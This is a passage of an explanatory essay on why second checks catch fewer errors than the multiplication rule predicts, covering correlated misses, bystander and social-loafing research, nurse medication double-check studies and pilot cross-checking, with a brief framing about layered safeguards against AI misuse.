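# Independent double-checks, diffusion of responsibility and layered safeguards against AI misuse

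## Why a second check should catch more errors, and what independence requires

A double-check is a second inspection of something that one person or device has already inspected. Hospitals have a second nurse confirm doses of high-risk drugs, airlines seat two pilots in a cockpit so that each can watch the other, and nuclear sites post extra guards. Engineers call this redundancy, which means giving the same protective task to more than one person, device or organisation. The reason for doing it is that a second person ought to catch most of the mistakes that get past the first.

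When two checks are independent, multiplying their miss rates gives the share of errors that gets past both. A check's miss rate is the share of real errors it fails to catch, and two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. If two independent checkers each have a miss rate of 30%, the first lets through 30 of 100 errors and the second misses 30% of those, so 9 errors survive both checks. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) apply the same rule to component failures. If one component fails with probability 1/10, two independent components both fail with probability 1/100, and three all fail with probability 1/1,000.

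The calculation assumes that the misses are independent and that each checker works as well in a pair as alone. People tend to take the second assumption for granted, but either can be false.

### Correlated misses and reduced effort

Some errors are hard for anyone to spot, and some checkers share the training or the habits that make them overlook the same thing. Correlated misses are misses that fall on the same items more often than chance would produce. A correlation coefficient, r, measures how strong the tendency is: it is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two checkers miss exactly the same errors. If each checker has a miss rate of p, the share of errors that both miss is

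joint miss rate = p² + r · p(1 − p)

The p² is the multiplication rule from before. The rest is what correlation adds. It is the covariance of the two misses, which equals r times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With p at 0.3 and r at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. That is more than twice the 9% given by the multiplication rule, although each checker still misses 30% of errors. If the first checker misses an error, the second has a 65% chance of missing it too.

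Nuclear engineers have long made this kind of adjustment. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method for estimating how often plant operators will make mistakes, raises the failure probability of a second action according to how far it depends on the first. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe the method's five levels, from zero to complete dependence, each with its own equation. The equation for high dependence puts the second failure halfway between its ordinary probability and certainty. This is equivalent to setting r at 0.5 and gives the same 65%. The method's developers assigned these values by judgement, which is why Yang and Park sought to update them with experimental data. Analysts also sometimes set a minimum joint probability when a calculation combines several human actions, because repeated multiplication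 soon yields probabilities too small to believe.

The multiplication rule can also mislead when the checkers' misses overlap no more than they would by chance (r = 0). Suppose each checker relaxes a little because the other is there, and each one's miss rate rises from 30% to 45%. The joint miss rate is then 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, rather than the 9% expected from the original rates.

These two problems leave nearly the same number of errors behind. Someone who saw only the total could not tell them apart, but the checkers' individual records would show the difference:

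| Situation | Each checker's miss rate | Second checker's miss rate on errors the first missed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, full effort | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Correlated misses (r = 0.5), full effort | 30% | 65% | 19.5% |
| Independent misses, reduced effort | 45% | 45% | about 20% |
| Correlated misses (r = 0.5), reduced effort | 45% | 72.5% | about 33% |

Correlated misses and reduced effort need different remedies. If misses are correlated, a manager can change what the second checker sees, or choose a second checker with different training or a different method. Urging both people to try harder does little about an error that neither is equipped to see. If effort has dropped, a second checker with different training may slacken just as much, so the manager has to make each person answerable for their own part. The bottom row is the worrying case, because when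 both problems occur together, the pair lets through more errors than one careful person working alone.

### Independent, primed and blinded checks

Two volunteers, Ana and Ben, count the cash from a school fair. Ana counts first and gets £412. If Ben then counts the money without knowing her total, his count is an independent double-check. If Ana tells him her total before he counts, his count is a primed double-check, because what she told him may influence it. He might recount if he gets £402 but stop if he gets £412, even if £412 is wrong.

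To measure how much harm Ana's remark does, a researcher could give the same box to a hundred volunteers and hide her total from half of them. Those fifty would be making blinded checks. A blinded check is a second check in an experiment where the experimenter withholds the first checker's verdict.

Two people who check independently can still miss the same errors. If two banknotes have stuck together, Ana and Ben may both count them as one, even if Ana keeps her total to herself. A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each checker misses 55% of them. Each checker then misses 30% of all errors. If their misses were independent across all errors, both checkers would miss the same error 9% of the time. The actual figure is about 15%, because the hard errors are hard for both of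 them. This happens even though the two never communicate and their misses are independent within each kind of error.

Even with the total hidden, Ben knows that Ana has already counted the box, and he may take less care over his own count. In the formula above, that would worsen p, not r. Cymek and colleagues argue more generally that people who know somebody else is doing the same task no longer meet the independence condition that the engineering rule requires. A valve closes just as tightly with a second valve behind it, but a person might well be less careful when someone else is also checking.

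### Diffusion of responsibility

The classic evidence that people do less when others are present comes from research on witnesses to emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, began with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police, though later researchers have disputed that account. Darley and Latané suspected that the number of onlookers contributed to the inaction, which commentators at the time had blamed on apathy and city life. When several people could help, they share the duty to do so and any blame for failing, and each can suppose that somebody else has already acted. This is diffusion of responsibility, the weakening of each person's sense of duty to act when others could also act.

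To test the idea, the researchers staged an emergency. Students at New York University sat alone in small rooms and talked over an intercom, supposedly about the personal problems of college life. Only one microphone was live at a time, so the students couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. All the voices except the student's own were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet, and the microphone cut out 125 seconds after the turn had begun. Some students believed that only they were listening, while others believed that one or four more people could hear. The researchers timed how long each student took to come out and report the seizure to an assistant at the end of the corridor.

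Among students who thought that only they could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the microphone cut out. The figure was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening and 31% among those who believed four others were. The average response time rose from 52 seconds in the first group to 166 in the last. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but 38% of the last group never did. The groups were small (13 students in the first and last, 26 in the middle one), but the difference between them was large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

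Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Personality tests did not predict who would help. When Darley and Latané asked about the other listeners, students said they had been aware of them but that this had not affected what they did. That is a good reason not to rely on checkers' word when they say that having a partner doesn't change how careful they are.

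So far this is about the individual listener, but the victim cares whether anyone comes. Darley and Latané worked this out as well. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, and they act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. This is the multiplication rule again, with 1 − P in place of the miss rate. With P set to the share who reported before the microphone cut out, the victim's chance of help is 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. If all five had stayed as responsive as a person alone, the chance that nobody came would have been less than one in 10,000. Instead, the four extra listeners did not improve the victim's chance of help, and early in the fit they reduced it. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a single listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

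Later work has confirmed that individuals help less often when others are present, though the size of the drop depends on the emergency. Barleben and O'Mahony's teaching chapter, *Bystander Effect*, reports that a 1981 review by Latané and Nida found people helped about 75% of the time when alone and less than 53% of the time in groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest average reduction of 0.35 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, which the British Psychological Society reported, a man became violent and a woman needed help. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants went to help if they were alone and only 6% if another person sat with them. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

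One plausible reading is that when danger is unmistakable, people are less likely to assume that someone else will deal with it or that nothing is wrong. If so, checkers are more likely to make these assumptions in routine work, because nearly everything they look at is fine and the few exceptions don't stand out.

### Social loafing

Unlike a bystander, who decides whether to act at all, a second checker usually does the check but may do it less carefully. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency of people to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

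The oldest evidence comes from Ringelmann's rope-pulling study, described in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979). One man pulled with an average force of 63 kg, while eight men together managed 248 kg, about half the sum of eight separate pulls. This result doesn't separate lost effort from poor coordination, since eight men on one rope may also pull at slightly different moments or in slightly different directions.

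Latané and colleagues separated the effects of reduced effort and poor coordination in an experiment on shouting. They brought male students into a soundproof room six at a time, blindfolded them, and played a loud recording of shouting through their headphones. They asked the students to shout as loudly as they could, sometimes alone and sometimes in groups of two or six. On some trials they led one student to believe that others were shouting with him when only he was shouting, so any loss had to come from reduced effort. Students shouted at 82% of their solo intensity with one imagined partner and at 74% with five. In real groups, output per person fell to 66% in pairs and 36% in groups of six. About half of the loss in this experiment came from poor coordination and half from loafing.

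Adding the first imagined partner caused a drop of 18 percentage points, and adding the next four caused a further drop of only 8. This is a problem for double-checks, because they go from one person to two.

Latané and colleagues offered several explanations, and the most useful one here is that nobody can single out one voice in a group, so people get only a fraction of the credit for shouting harder and escape blame for slacking off. They predicted that the loss would disappear if each person's contribution were identifiable and rewards depended on it. Schimmel and Daniel, in *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, cite later studies that support much of this, finding that people loaf considerably less when they expect someone to evaluate their own work and stay more engaged when the task matters to them.

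A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Karau and Williams found loafing across many kinds of task and many groups of people. Their explanation, as Cymek and colleagues summarise it, is that people put effort into a collective task only to the degree that they expect it to help produce an outcome they value. This fits checking well, because one catch is enough and a second person who finds the same error adds nothing, whereas in shouting every voice adds to the total. On this account, someone who trusts a diligent partner has little reason to look closely.

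Still, shouting in a laboratory is very different from a nurse checking a syringe. It is physical and dull, and nobody suffers if it goes badly. Latané and colleagues mention one experiment closer to checking, in which people who judged poems and editorials as part of an anonymous group reported putting less thought into it than people who judged alone. But that result concerns self-reported effort, which is not the same as accuracy. For a rough sense of scale only, suppose that a checker who catches 70% of errors alone catches 82% as many when working with a partner. Each checker's miss rate then rises from 30% to about 43%, and if their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is about 18%. The 45% in the earlier example is therefore not unreasonable, though only experiments on actual checking can show whether it is right.

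### One person's effort and the group's result

Extra people can still help even if each person does less when others are present, as footage of real street fights shows. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied 219 public conflicts recorded by surveillance cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. They counted any attempt by a bystander to calm things down as an intervention, such as gesturing, blocking the way between the parties or pulling an aggressor back. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, although on average just under 4 of the roughly 16 bystanders present did so.

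Each additional bystander was also associated with about 10% higher odds that somebody would intervene. The study is observational and covers city centres with many bars and clubs, so larger crowds may not have caused the increase. Philpot and colleagues counted fairly mild acts, such as an open-handed calming gesture, as interventions, but they could not count spoken attempts to help because the footage was silent.

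Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether each bystander becomes less willing to help as the crowd grows. The evidence from violent situations is mixed. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse. But Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, also used footage of violent incidents, and found that individual bystanders were less likely to step in when more people were present. This is consistent with the 90.9%, because each person's chance of acting can fall while the chance that somebody acts rises, as long as the extra people make up for that drop.

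The same distinction between individual and group performance applies to every study of double-checks. People may check less carefully with a partner, yet the pair may still miss fewer errors than one person would, and the pair's performance is usually what matters for safety. Suppose two checkers would each miss 30% of errors when working alone. If their misses are independent, each one's miss rate would have to rise to about 55% before the pair did no better than one person working alone. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, a rise to about 42% is enough. A study that reports only individual effort therefore can't show whether the pair does better than one person, and a study that reports only the pair's total can't separate reduced effort from shared blind spots.

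Double-checks also have less room for error than crowds do. If 12 people in a crowd of 16 stand by, four can still step in, whereas a double-check adds only one person. That person also has to notice that something is wrong before deciding what to do, while the people in the footage could already see the fight.

The same question arises for AI misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon, for example, may have to get past an AI developer, a cloud host and a gene synthesis company. Each of these safeguard operators (the people or organisations that run safeguards) is in charge of one layer, meaning one safeguard in the series. People often estimate the layers' combined protection by multiplying their miss rates, which is right only if the layers tend to miss different attempts and no operator takes less care because the others are there.

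## Medication double-checks by nurses

To give a hospital patient a drug, a nurse has to read the prescription, pick out the right product, calculate and measure the dose, and give it to the right person by the right route. In a double-check, a second nurse verifies some or all of these steps. American hospitals took up the practice in the 1960s, borrowing the idea of redundancy from engineering. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), it then spread worldwide through policy and professional habit rather than good evidence that it worked. Johanna Westbrook directs a research centre on health systems and safety at Macquarie University in Sydney. Westbrook is not neutral, having helped form a coalition to end mandatory double-checks, but also led two of the most informative studies of the practice, one on real wards and one in simulation.

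### How nurses check on real wards

In 2016 Westbrook's team watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in a Sydney hospital. Observers with nursing or pharmacy training shadowed the nurses and recorded what they gave and whether and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors, without knowing which doses had been double-checked. The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for most drugs, explained the idea at length and included a flow chart of the two nurses' roles.

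Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, only 36 (1.0%) got an independent one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a primed one, and for the remaining 231 (6.5%) the nurses left out a step or did no double-check. The observers counted a check as primed if one nurse told the other any details at any step, so the category includes both checks where a nurse mentioned the drug's name in passing and checks that two nurses did entirely together.

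The mandatory checks made no clear difference to errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are so high because the team counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except doses given at the wrong time. After adjusting for 13 features of the patients, the nurses and the circumstances, the team estimated that the odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one, which would be a slight improvement. But the 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.21, where 1 means no difference. If 71 of 100 doses go wrong without a double-check, that means between 61 and 75 would go wrong with one. The interval is wide partly because so few doses went without a check, and it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

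The policy made double-checks optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk products such as creams and vitamins. Nurses double-checked 416 of them. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Wrong doses accounted for most of the difference. Only seven of the voluntary checks were independent, so if the checks helped, they did so despite the priming. Perhaps a nurse who asks for an optional check has a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something specific to check.

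This was an observational study in which the researchers did not assign the double-checks, so other differences between checked and unchecked doses could explain the results. The nurses who chose to double-check were less likely to be multitasking, and a nurse who isn't multitasking probably makes fewer errors with or without a colleague. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but they could not adjust for things that nobody recorded, such as how awkward a calculation was or how unsure the nurse felt. The bias could also run the other way for the mandatory checks. If nurses skipped them mainly for doses that looked simple, the checked doses would have been harder, and checking would look worse than it is.

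Observation is much better at measuring how often something happens, and the Sydney study's evidence on that is hard to dispute. Over 90% of the mandatory checks were primed, even though the hospital had made an effort to explain why they should not be. Because so few checks were independent, the study provides almost no evidence on whether independent double-checks work. The observers saw only 43 of them in 5,140 doses, and the team had to pool them with the primed ones for its analysis.

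### Why nurses prime each other

Vague rules are part of the problem in some hospitals. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, examined policies from 82 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals in England. All 82 required double-checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required them for every medicine given to children. But only 63% said that the two checks must be independent, and only 26% explained how to do that or why it matters. They also surveyed medication safety officers, the staff who encourage hospitals to report drug errors and learn from them. Of the 48 who replied, 4% thought that practice always followed the policy. One officer worried that "each person relies more on the other person's check than their own".

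The Sydney policy was not vague, though, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Many practitioners don't think a double-check needs to be independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, has long promoted independent checks. Its *Independent Double Checks* cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Many also see the main purpose of a double-check as sharing responsibility for the drug. This is very close to diffusion of responsibility, except that the nurses consider it a benefit. They may be right, since Halligan and colleagues suggest that the reassurance of a second nurse's check could support nurses' well-being whether or not it catches errors.

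Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) draws on 991 drug error reports and 40 interviews with health professionals at a hospital in northern England. The reports included errors that a double-check had missed, and the follow-up did not appear to examine how the check had failed. Thirty-four interviewees discussed double-checking at length and considered it inconsistent. Their explanations fell into four groups: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

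Deference can lead two nurses to miss the same error even when both are paying attention. A junior nurse may notice something odd about a dose that a senior colleague has drawn up, assume that the senior nurse knows better, and sign. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, notes that researchers running a simulation saw this kind of deference. It adds that hiding the first nurse's answer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the second nurse usually knows who prepared the drug and may trust that person's work.

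Lack of time and space also pushes nurses towards checking together. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) reports on 230 hours of observation in three English children's units. The drug preparation rooms were too small for everyone who needed them. In one, a computer on a trolley took up a person's space, and the room became overcrowded whenever two nurses worked there. Nurses therefore prepared most drugs at the nurses' station, surrounded by alarms, doorbells and parents with questions. The study looked at how staff handle medicines in general, not at priming in particular, but two nurses who are crowded around one screen and expecting to be interrupted could easily end up reading the prescription aloud to each other.

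*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, found similar obstacles. Nurses skipped or cut short the check because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded rooms, because no second nurse was free, or because they saw little risk. Four studies tried remedies, such as written reminders, training with feedback and audits based on barcode scans. Some of these raised adherence, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Adherence is also a weak measure, since researchers often record whether a second nurse signed for the drug rather than whether that nurse checked it separately.

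Nurses can sign for a double-check without having done every step. In a study at a British children's hospital, included in Koyama and colleagues' review, observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses and recorded whether they double-checked each of 15 steps. The nurses double-checked 11 of the steps at least 90% of the time, but dose calculations only 30% of the time. Dose calculations are the worst step to leave unchecked, because two people who do the same calculation separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulated hospital room in which staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

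### The 2020 review and the case for selective checks

Koyama and colleagues, who include Westbrook, searched for all studies published up to October 2018 that measured either the effect of double-checks on drug errors or how often nurses did them, and found 13. They concluded that there is insufficient evidence that double-checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. This conclusion reflects the poor evidence and does not show that double-checks are ineffective. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and the reviewers rated only three as good. Of those three, one recorded only how often nurses double-checked, one found no significant difference in errors, and one found that double-checks were associated with far fewer errors.

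The favourable study took place in Finland, where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses to adults. The odds of an error with a double-check were less than half the odds without one (odds ratio 0.44). As in the Sydney study, nurses chose which doses to double-check, which weakens the evidence.

Two randomised trials on real wards also seemed to favour double-checks, but the evidence looked weaker once the reviewers examined how each trial had counted errors. In an Australian trial from 1992, two geriatric wards switched between single and double checks while a third double-checked throughout. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, staff recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks, or one fewer error for every 1,160 or so doses. If each second check took the 6.4 minutes that Westbrook's team measured in Sydney, avoiding one recorded error would take about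 124 hours of nursing time. The true benefit could be larger, because the trial found some kinds of error only if somebody reported them. But error rates fell on all three wards during the trial, including the one that always double-checked, so taking part may itself have made nurses more careful. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the trial's researchers doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically.

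The other ward trial covered 5,238 insulin injections and initially showed 28% lower odds of an error with double-checks. After the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections, the estimate shrank to 15% and was no longer statistically significant. They had also searched patients' records for errors in the single-check group, but relied on nurses to report their own errors anonymously in the double-check group. People report fewer errors than a records search finds, so this would have made double-checks look good even if they did nothing. A later review of checking in the aviation and chemical industries also found no improvement from a second person.

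In 2019, the year before the review came out, ISMP argued that independent double-checks can catch up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. This is right if the second person catches 95% of the remaining errors. But the two studies behind the 95% figure were about pharmacies. In one, staff caught 95% of dispensing errors, and in the other, researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Pharmacists checking a finished product in a dispensary have a very different job from nurses on a ward.

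Other studies that ISMP lists were less encouraging. In a 2010 simulation, nurses acting as second checkers and using a checklist caught only 15% of errors in which the drug was meant for a different patient. When the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80%. They improved because they knew what to check, not because they had become more diligent in general. If a double-check catches only a third of errors, an error rate of 10% falls to 6.7%, which is an improvement but still far above 0.5%.

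According to ISMP, a second person is likely to catch errors that originate with one individual, such as a slip in a calculation, because somebody else doing the same sum will rarely repeat it. Errors that come from the surroundings, such as a confusing label or two packages that look alike, tend to mislead both nurses even when the second checks alone. Keeping quiet during the check therefore helps most with individual slips.

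The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) advises against requiring double-checks for all high-risk drugs or for all children. It prefers barcode scanners for confirming that the drug, dose and patient are correct. It would reserve the second nurse for tasks such as checking the settings of an infusion pump, and only after looking at what other checks are already in place. In ISMP's example, the prescriber, the electronic record, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists may all have calculated a cancer patient's body surface area before a nurse is asked to do it again, while nobody has checked that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle.

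There is a little evidence that double-checking fewer drugs might work better. *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey, reports that double-checking only high-risk drugs at the preparation stage detected errors more effectively than double-checking all drugs. Such surveys are hard to interpret, however, because a unit that records more errors may be making more of them or looking harder for them.

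### Two trials in simulated wards

The good-quality trial in which Koyama and colleagues found no significant difference was a simulation, so the researchers could plant errors and know exactly how many there were to find. That trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses look after a simulated adult patient. The researchers randomised the pairs to give either insulin, which hospital policy said two nurses must check, or midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. Each pair faced a wrong dose and a vial of the wrong drug.

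Nurses checking alone caught the wrong dose 9% of the time and the wrong vial 54% of the time. Pairs caught the wrong dose 33% of the time and the wrong vial 100% of the time. It is not surprising that the wrong vial was easier to catch, since a vial's name is on its label and catching a wrong dose takes a calculation. Two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose, which could have been very dangerous for a real patient.

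The estimates are very imprecise because there were so few pairs. The odds ratio for the wrong dose was 5.0, but its confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 27.74, which includes 1, the value for no effect. For the wrong vial, the interval ran from 1.0 to 408.5. Berdot, a hospital pharmacist in Paris, nonetheless concluded in a commentary on the trial that double-checking seems to be effective, but asked for more evaluations.

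The two groups also gave different drugs, which is a more serious problem. Nurses know that insulin is dangerous and may take more care with it whatever the policy. The size of the effect strengthens this suspicion. If one nurse catches 9% of wrong doses, two independent nurses should catch about 17%, and if one catches 54% of wrong vials, two should catch about 79%. The pairs caught more than this in both cases. Talking a problem through could have helped them do so, but a difference between the drugs or luck could also explain the result. Within the double-check group, pairs that checked independently caught both errors more often than pairs that primed each other. That supports ISMP's advice, though the groups were tiny and the nurses chose how to check.

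Westbrook's team published a better test in March 2026. They recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. Every nurse worked under both conditions, checking alone and taking part in an independent double-check. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and which set of drugs went with each, so neither condition was tied to a particular drug. This avoids the problem in the trial by Douglass and colleagues. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to catch a planted error.

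Pairs of nurses caught 77.7% of the errors, compared with 66.3% for single nurses. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher for pairs (confidence interval 1% to 21%). Independent double-checks therefore helped overall, but they took about five extra minutes for each set of drugs.

But the benefit came entirely from experienced nurses. Those with at least five years of clinical experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, while those with less than five years caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs. That fall was not statistically significant, and the adjusted estimate was a drop of only 2%, so the safest reading is that the second nurse added nothing measurable. Oddly, the less experienced nurses caught more errors than the experienced ones when working alone, a difference Westbrook describes as significant.

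### How the pairs compare with two independent checkers

The single-check results give the catch rate that pairs would have had if the multiplication rule held. A nurse who catches 66.3% of errors misses 33.7%. If two such nurses worked as carefully as they do alone and their misses were independent, both would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or about 11%, of errors, so the pair would catch about 89%. The calculation in the table does not come from the study. It counts an error as caught if either nurse catches it, and it assumes that both nurses in a pair come from the same experience group. If some pairs mixed the two groups, the last two rows would be less accurate.

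| Nurses | Caught by one nurse alone | Predicted for two independent nurses | Caught by pairs in the trial | Correlation (r) that would explain the result without any drop in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 89% | 77.7% | 0.49 |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 86% | 82.5% | 0.17 |
| Early-career | 73.0% | 93% | 67.0% | None |

Overall, the pairs fell about 11 percentage points short of the prediction and achieved only half of the predicted improvement. This could happen even if the nurses checked as carefully as they would alone, because some planted errors were presumably hard for everybody. A correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses would explain the whole shortfall. Experienced pairs came within 4 points of the prediction, so a much weaker correlation would explain their shortfall.

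Early-career pairs caught 67.0% of errors, compared with 73.0% for single early-career nurses. Correlation between the two nurses' misses cannot explain this gap, because a pair who missed exactly the same errors would still catch 73.0%. The gap could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the pairs ran from 57.3% to 75.4%. The other possibility is that early-career nurses were less careful when they knew a colleague would also check.

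Westbrook's team tested for social loafing by comparing nurses who checked alone with nurses who went first in a double-check. A nurse who goes first has not heard anybody else's answer, so neither priming nor deference to an earlier verdict can explain a worse performance. The only difference is that somebody else will check afterwards. Early-career nurses showed social loafing in this everyday task, detecting errors at a rate 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair.

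Westbrook writes that, across all nurses, they were 10% less likely to detect an error in pairs than alone. This figure refers to each nurse's own performance, not the pair's, and would lower the individual detection rate from 66.3% to about 60%. Pairs still caught more errors than single nurses did, 77.7% in total, because the second nurse to check more than made up for the first nurse's worse performance.

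Two nurses who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. By this rough estimate, reduced effort would account for about 5 of the 11 percentage points of the shortfall, and overlapping misses for the other 6. This assumes that the second nurse reduces effort as much as the first, which might not be true. The second nurse has nobody left to rely on, but also knows that a colleague has already looked.

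Among early-career nurses, the second check added very little. If the 26% is a ratio, the nurse who went first caught about 58 of every 100 errors. The pair caught 67, so the second nurse found only about 9 of the remaining 42. The same nurse working alone would have found 73 of 100. The remaining errors were no doubt harder to find than average, but a drop that steep suggests second checkers, too, may have been relying on their colleagues.

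The 77.7% can't be applied directly to hospitals, because the trial compared single checks with independent double-checks, which nurses on the Sydney wards hardly ever did. It did not test the primed checks that nurses usually do. Most of the participating nurses also told the researchers that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. Independent checks could therefore bring a modest benefit, but hospitals have not managed to make them routine, and there is little sign that the checks they have made compulsory help.

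### Removing mandatory double-checks

If mandatory double-checks prevent few errors, hospitals should be able to drop them without harming patients. In a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues, which Westbrook summarises, an American intensive care unit for children stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs. The researchers tracked outcomes among 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital.

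This is reassuring, especially as the drugs were dangerous and the patients fragile. But much else can change in a hospital in 40 months, and one unit's results may not apply to others. A study of this size also provides little evidence about very rare disasters, which are often the reason for having the check. If dropping it led to one extra death per 10,000 children, the most likely number of extra deaths among 4,417 would be zero. Koyama and colleagues note that their review similarly could not capture catastrophic errors that a second nurse had caught just in time.

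Westbrook has won $5 million to replace double-checks with a strengthened single check in ten Australian hospitals that treat children. In *Nursing shift to make medicine safer for kids*, Macquarie University estimates that this could free more than 500,000 nursing hours a year. The university also writes that Westbrook's research shows that double-checking does not improve the detection of errors. That is a fair summary of the results for the mandatory, mostly primed checks on the Sydney wards, but it is too strong as a general claim, because independent double-checks did improve detection in the 2026 trial, at least for experienced nurses.

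In England, a research programme called the Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I) is taking smaller steps towards the same goal. Its researchers estimate that double-checks cost the NHS between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year in nurses' time, according to the study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry (2026). They also worry that waiting for a second nurse delays urgent drugs.

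*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan, now at the feasibility stage, to remove routine double-checks from six hospital services in three NHS trusts. The plan excludes cancer wards, which have their own procedures. The electronic prescribing system will no longer prompt for a second signature, and ward policy will make a single check the default. Nurses will be trained to check alone, and managers will promise not to blame anyone if something goes wrong. Each ward will also receive regular feedback on its errors and delays.

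The policy encourages what the researchers call a supported single check, in which one nurse does the whole check but discusses a specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation, with a colleague. This resembles the voluntary checks that were associated with fewer errors in Sydney, and it leaves one person clearly responsible for the dose. The researchers recommend it particularly for newly qualified and temporary staff. In the 2026 trial, though, early-career nurses did better than experienced nurses when checking alone, so it isn't obvious that they need support most.

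Recruitment had not begun when the study's registry entry was last updated in August 2026. The first participants were due to be enrolled on 1 September 2026, and the study was due to end in April 2028. Research nurses will observe between 360 and 1,080 doses, roughly half before the change and half after. The study has no control group, and the researchers do not plan to test whether any difference in errors is statistically significant. They want to find out whether wards can make the change and whether the measurements work well enough for a randomised trial.

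That trial would test whether single checks are non-inferior to double-checks, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. One condition for going ahead is that the researchers can set this margin and recruit enough wards to test it, which will not be easy. If 10% of doses contain an error and the margin is 2 percentage points, a standard calculation gives about 3,500 doses in each group, and more after adjusting for differences between nurses and between wards.

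## Two pilots monitoring one aircraft

A nurse doing a double-check looks at one dose and then goes back to other work, but two airline pilots check each other for the whole flight. The captain outranks the first officer, but either can be the flying pilot, who controls the aircraft directly or through the autopilot. The other is the monitoring pilot, who typically handles the radio and watches the instruments and the flying pilot's actions. They commonly swap roles after each leg.

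Both pilots also use checklists. Before most of them, a pilot sets the relevant switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow. The monitoring pilot then reads out the most critical items one at a time. At "landing gear", for example, the flying pilot looks at the indicator and answers "down, three green", meaning that three green lights show the wheels are locked down. The monitoring pilot then looks too, so a critical setting should be looked at three times, counting the flow.

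These safeguards can still fail. In August 2005, maintenance staff had apparently left the cabin pressure system of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in manual mode. The pilots missed the setting three times: when they prepared the cockpit, on the checklist before starting the engines, and on the checklist after take-off. They passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft climbed. It flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard. If each check had a 1 in 100 chance of missing such an error, and the checks were independent, the chance of all three missing it would be one in a million. But the same two pilots did all three checks, presumably expecting each time to find the switch in its usual position.

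### Deviations on 60 ordinary flights

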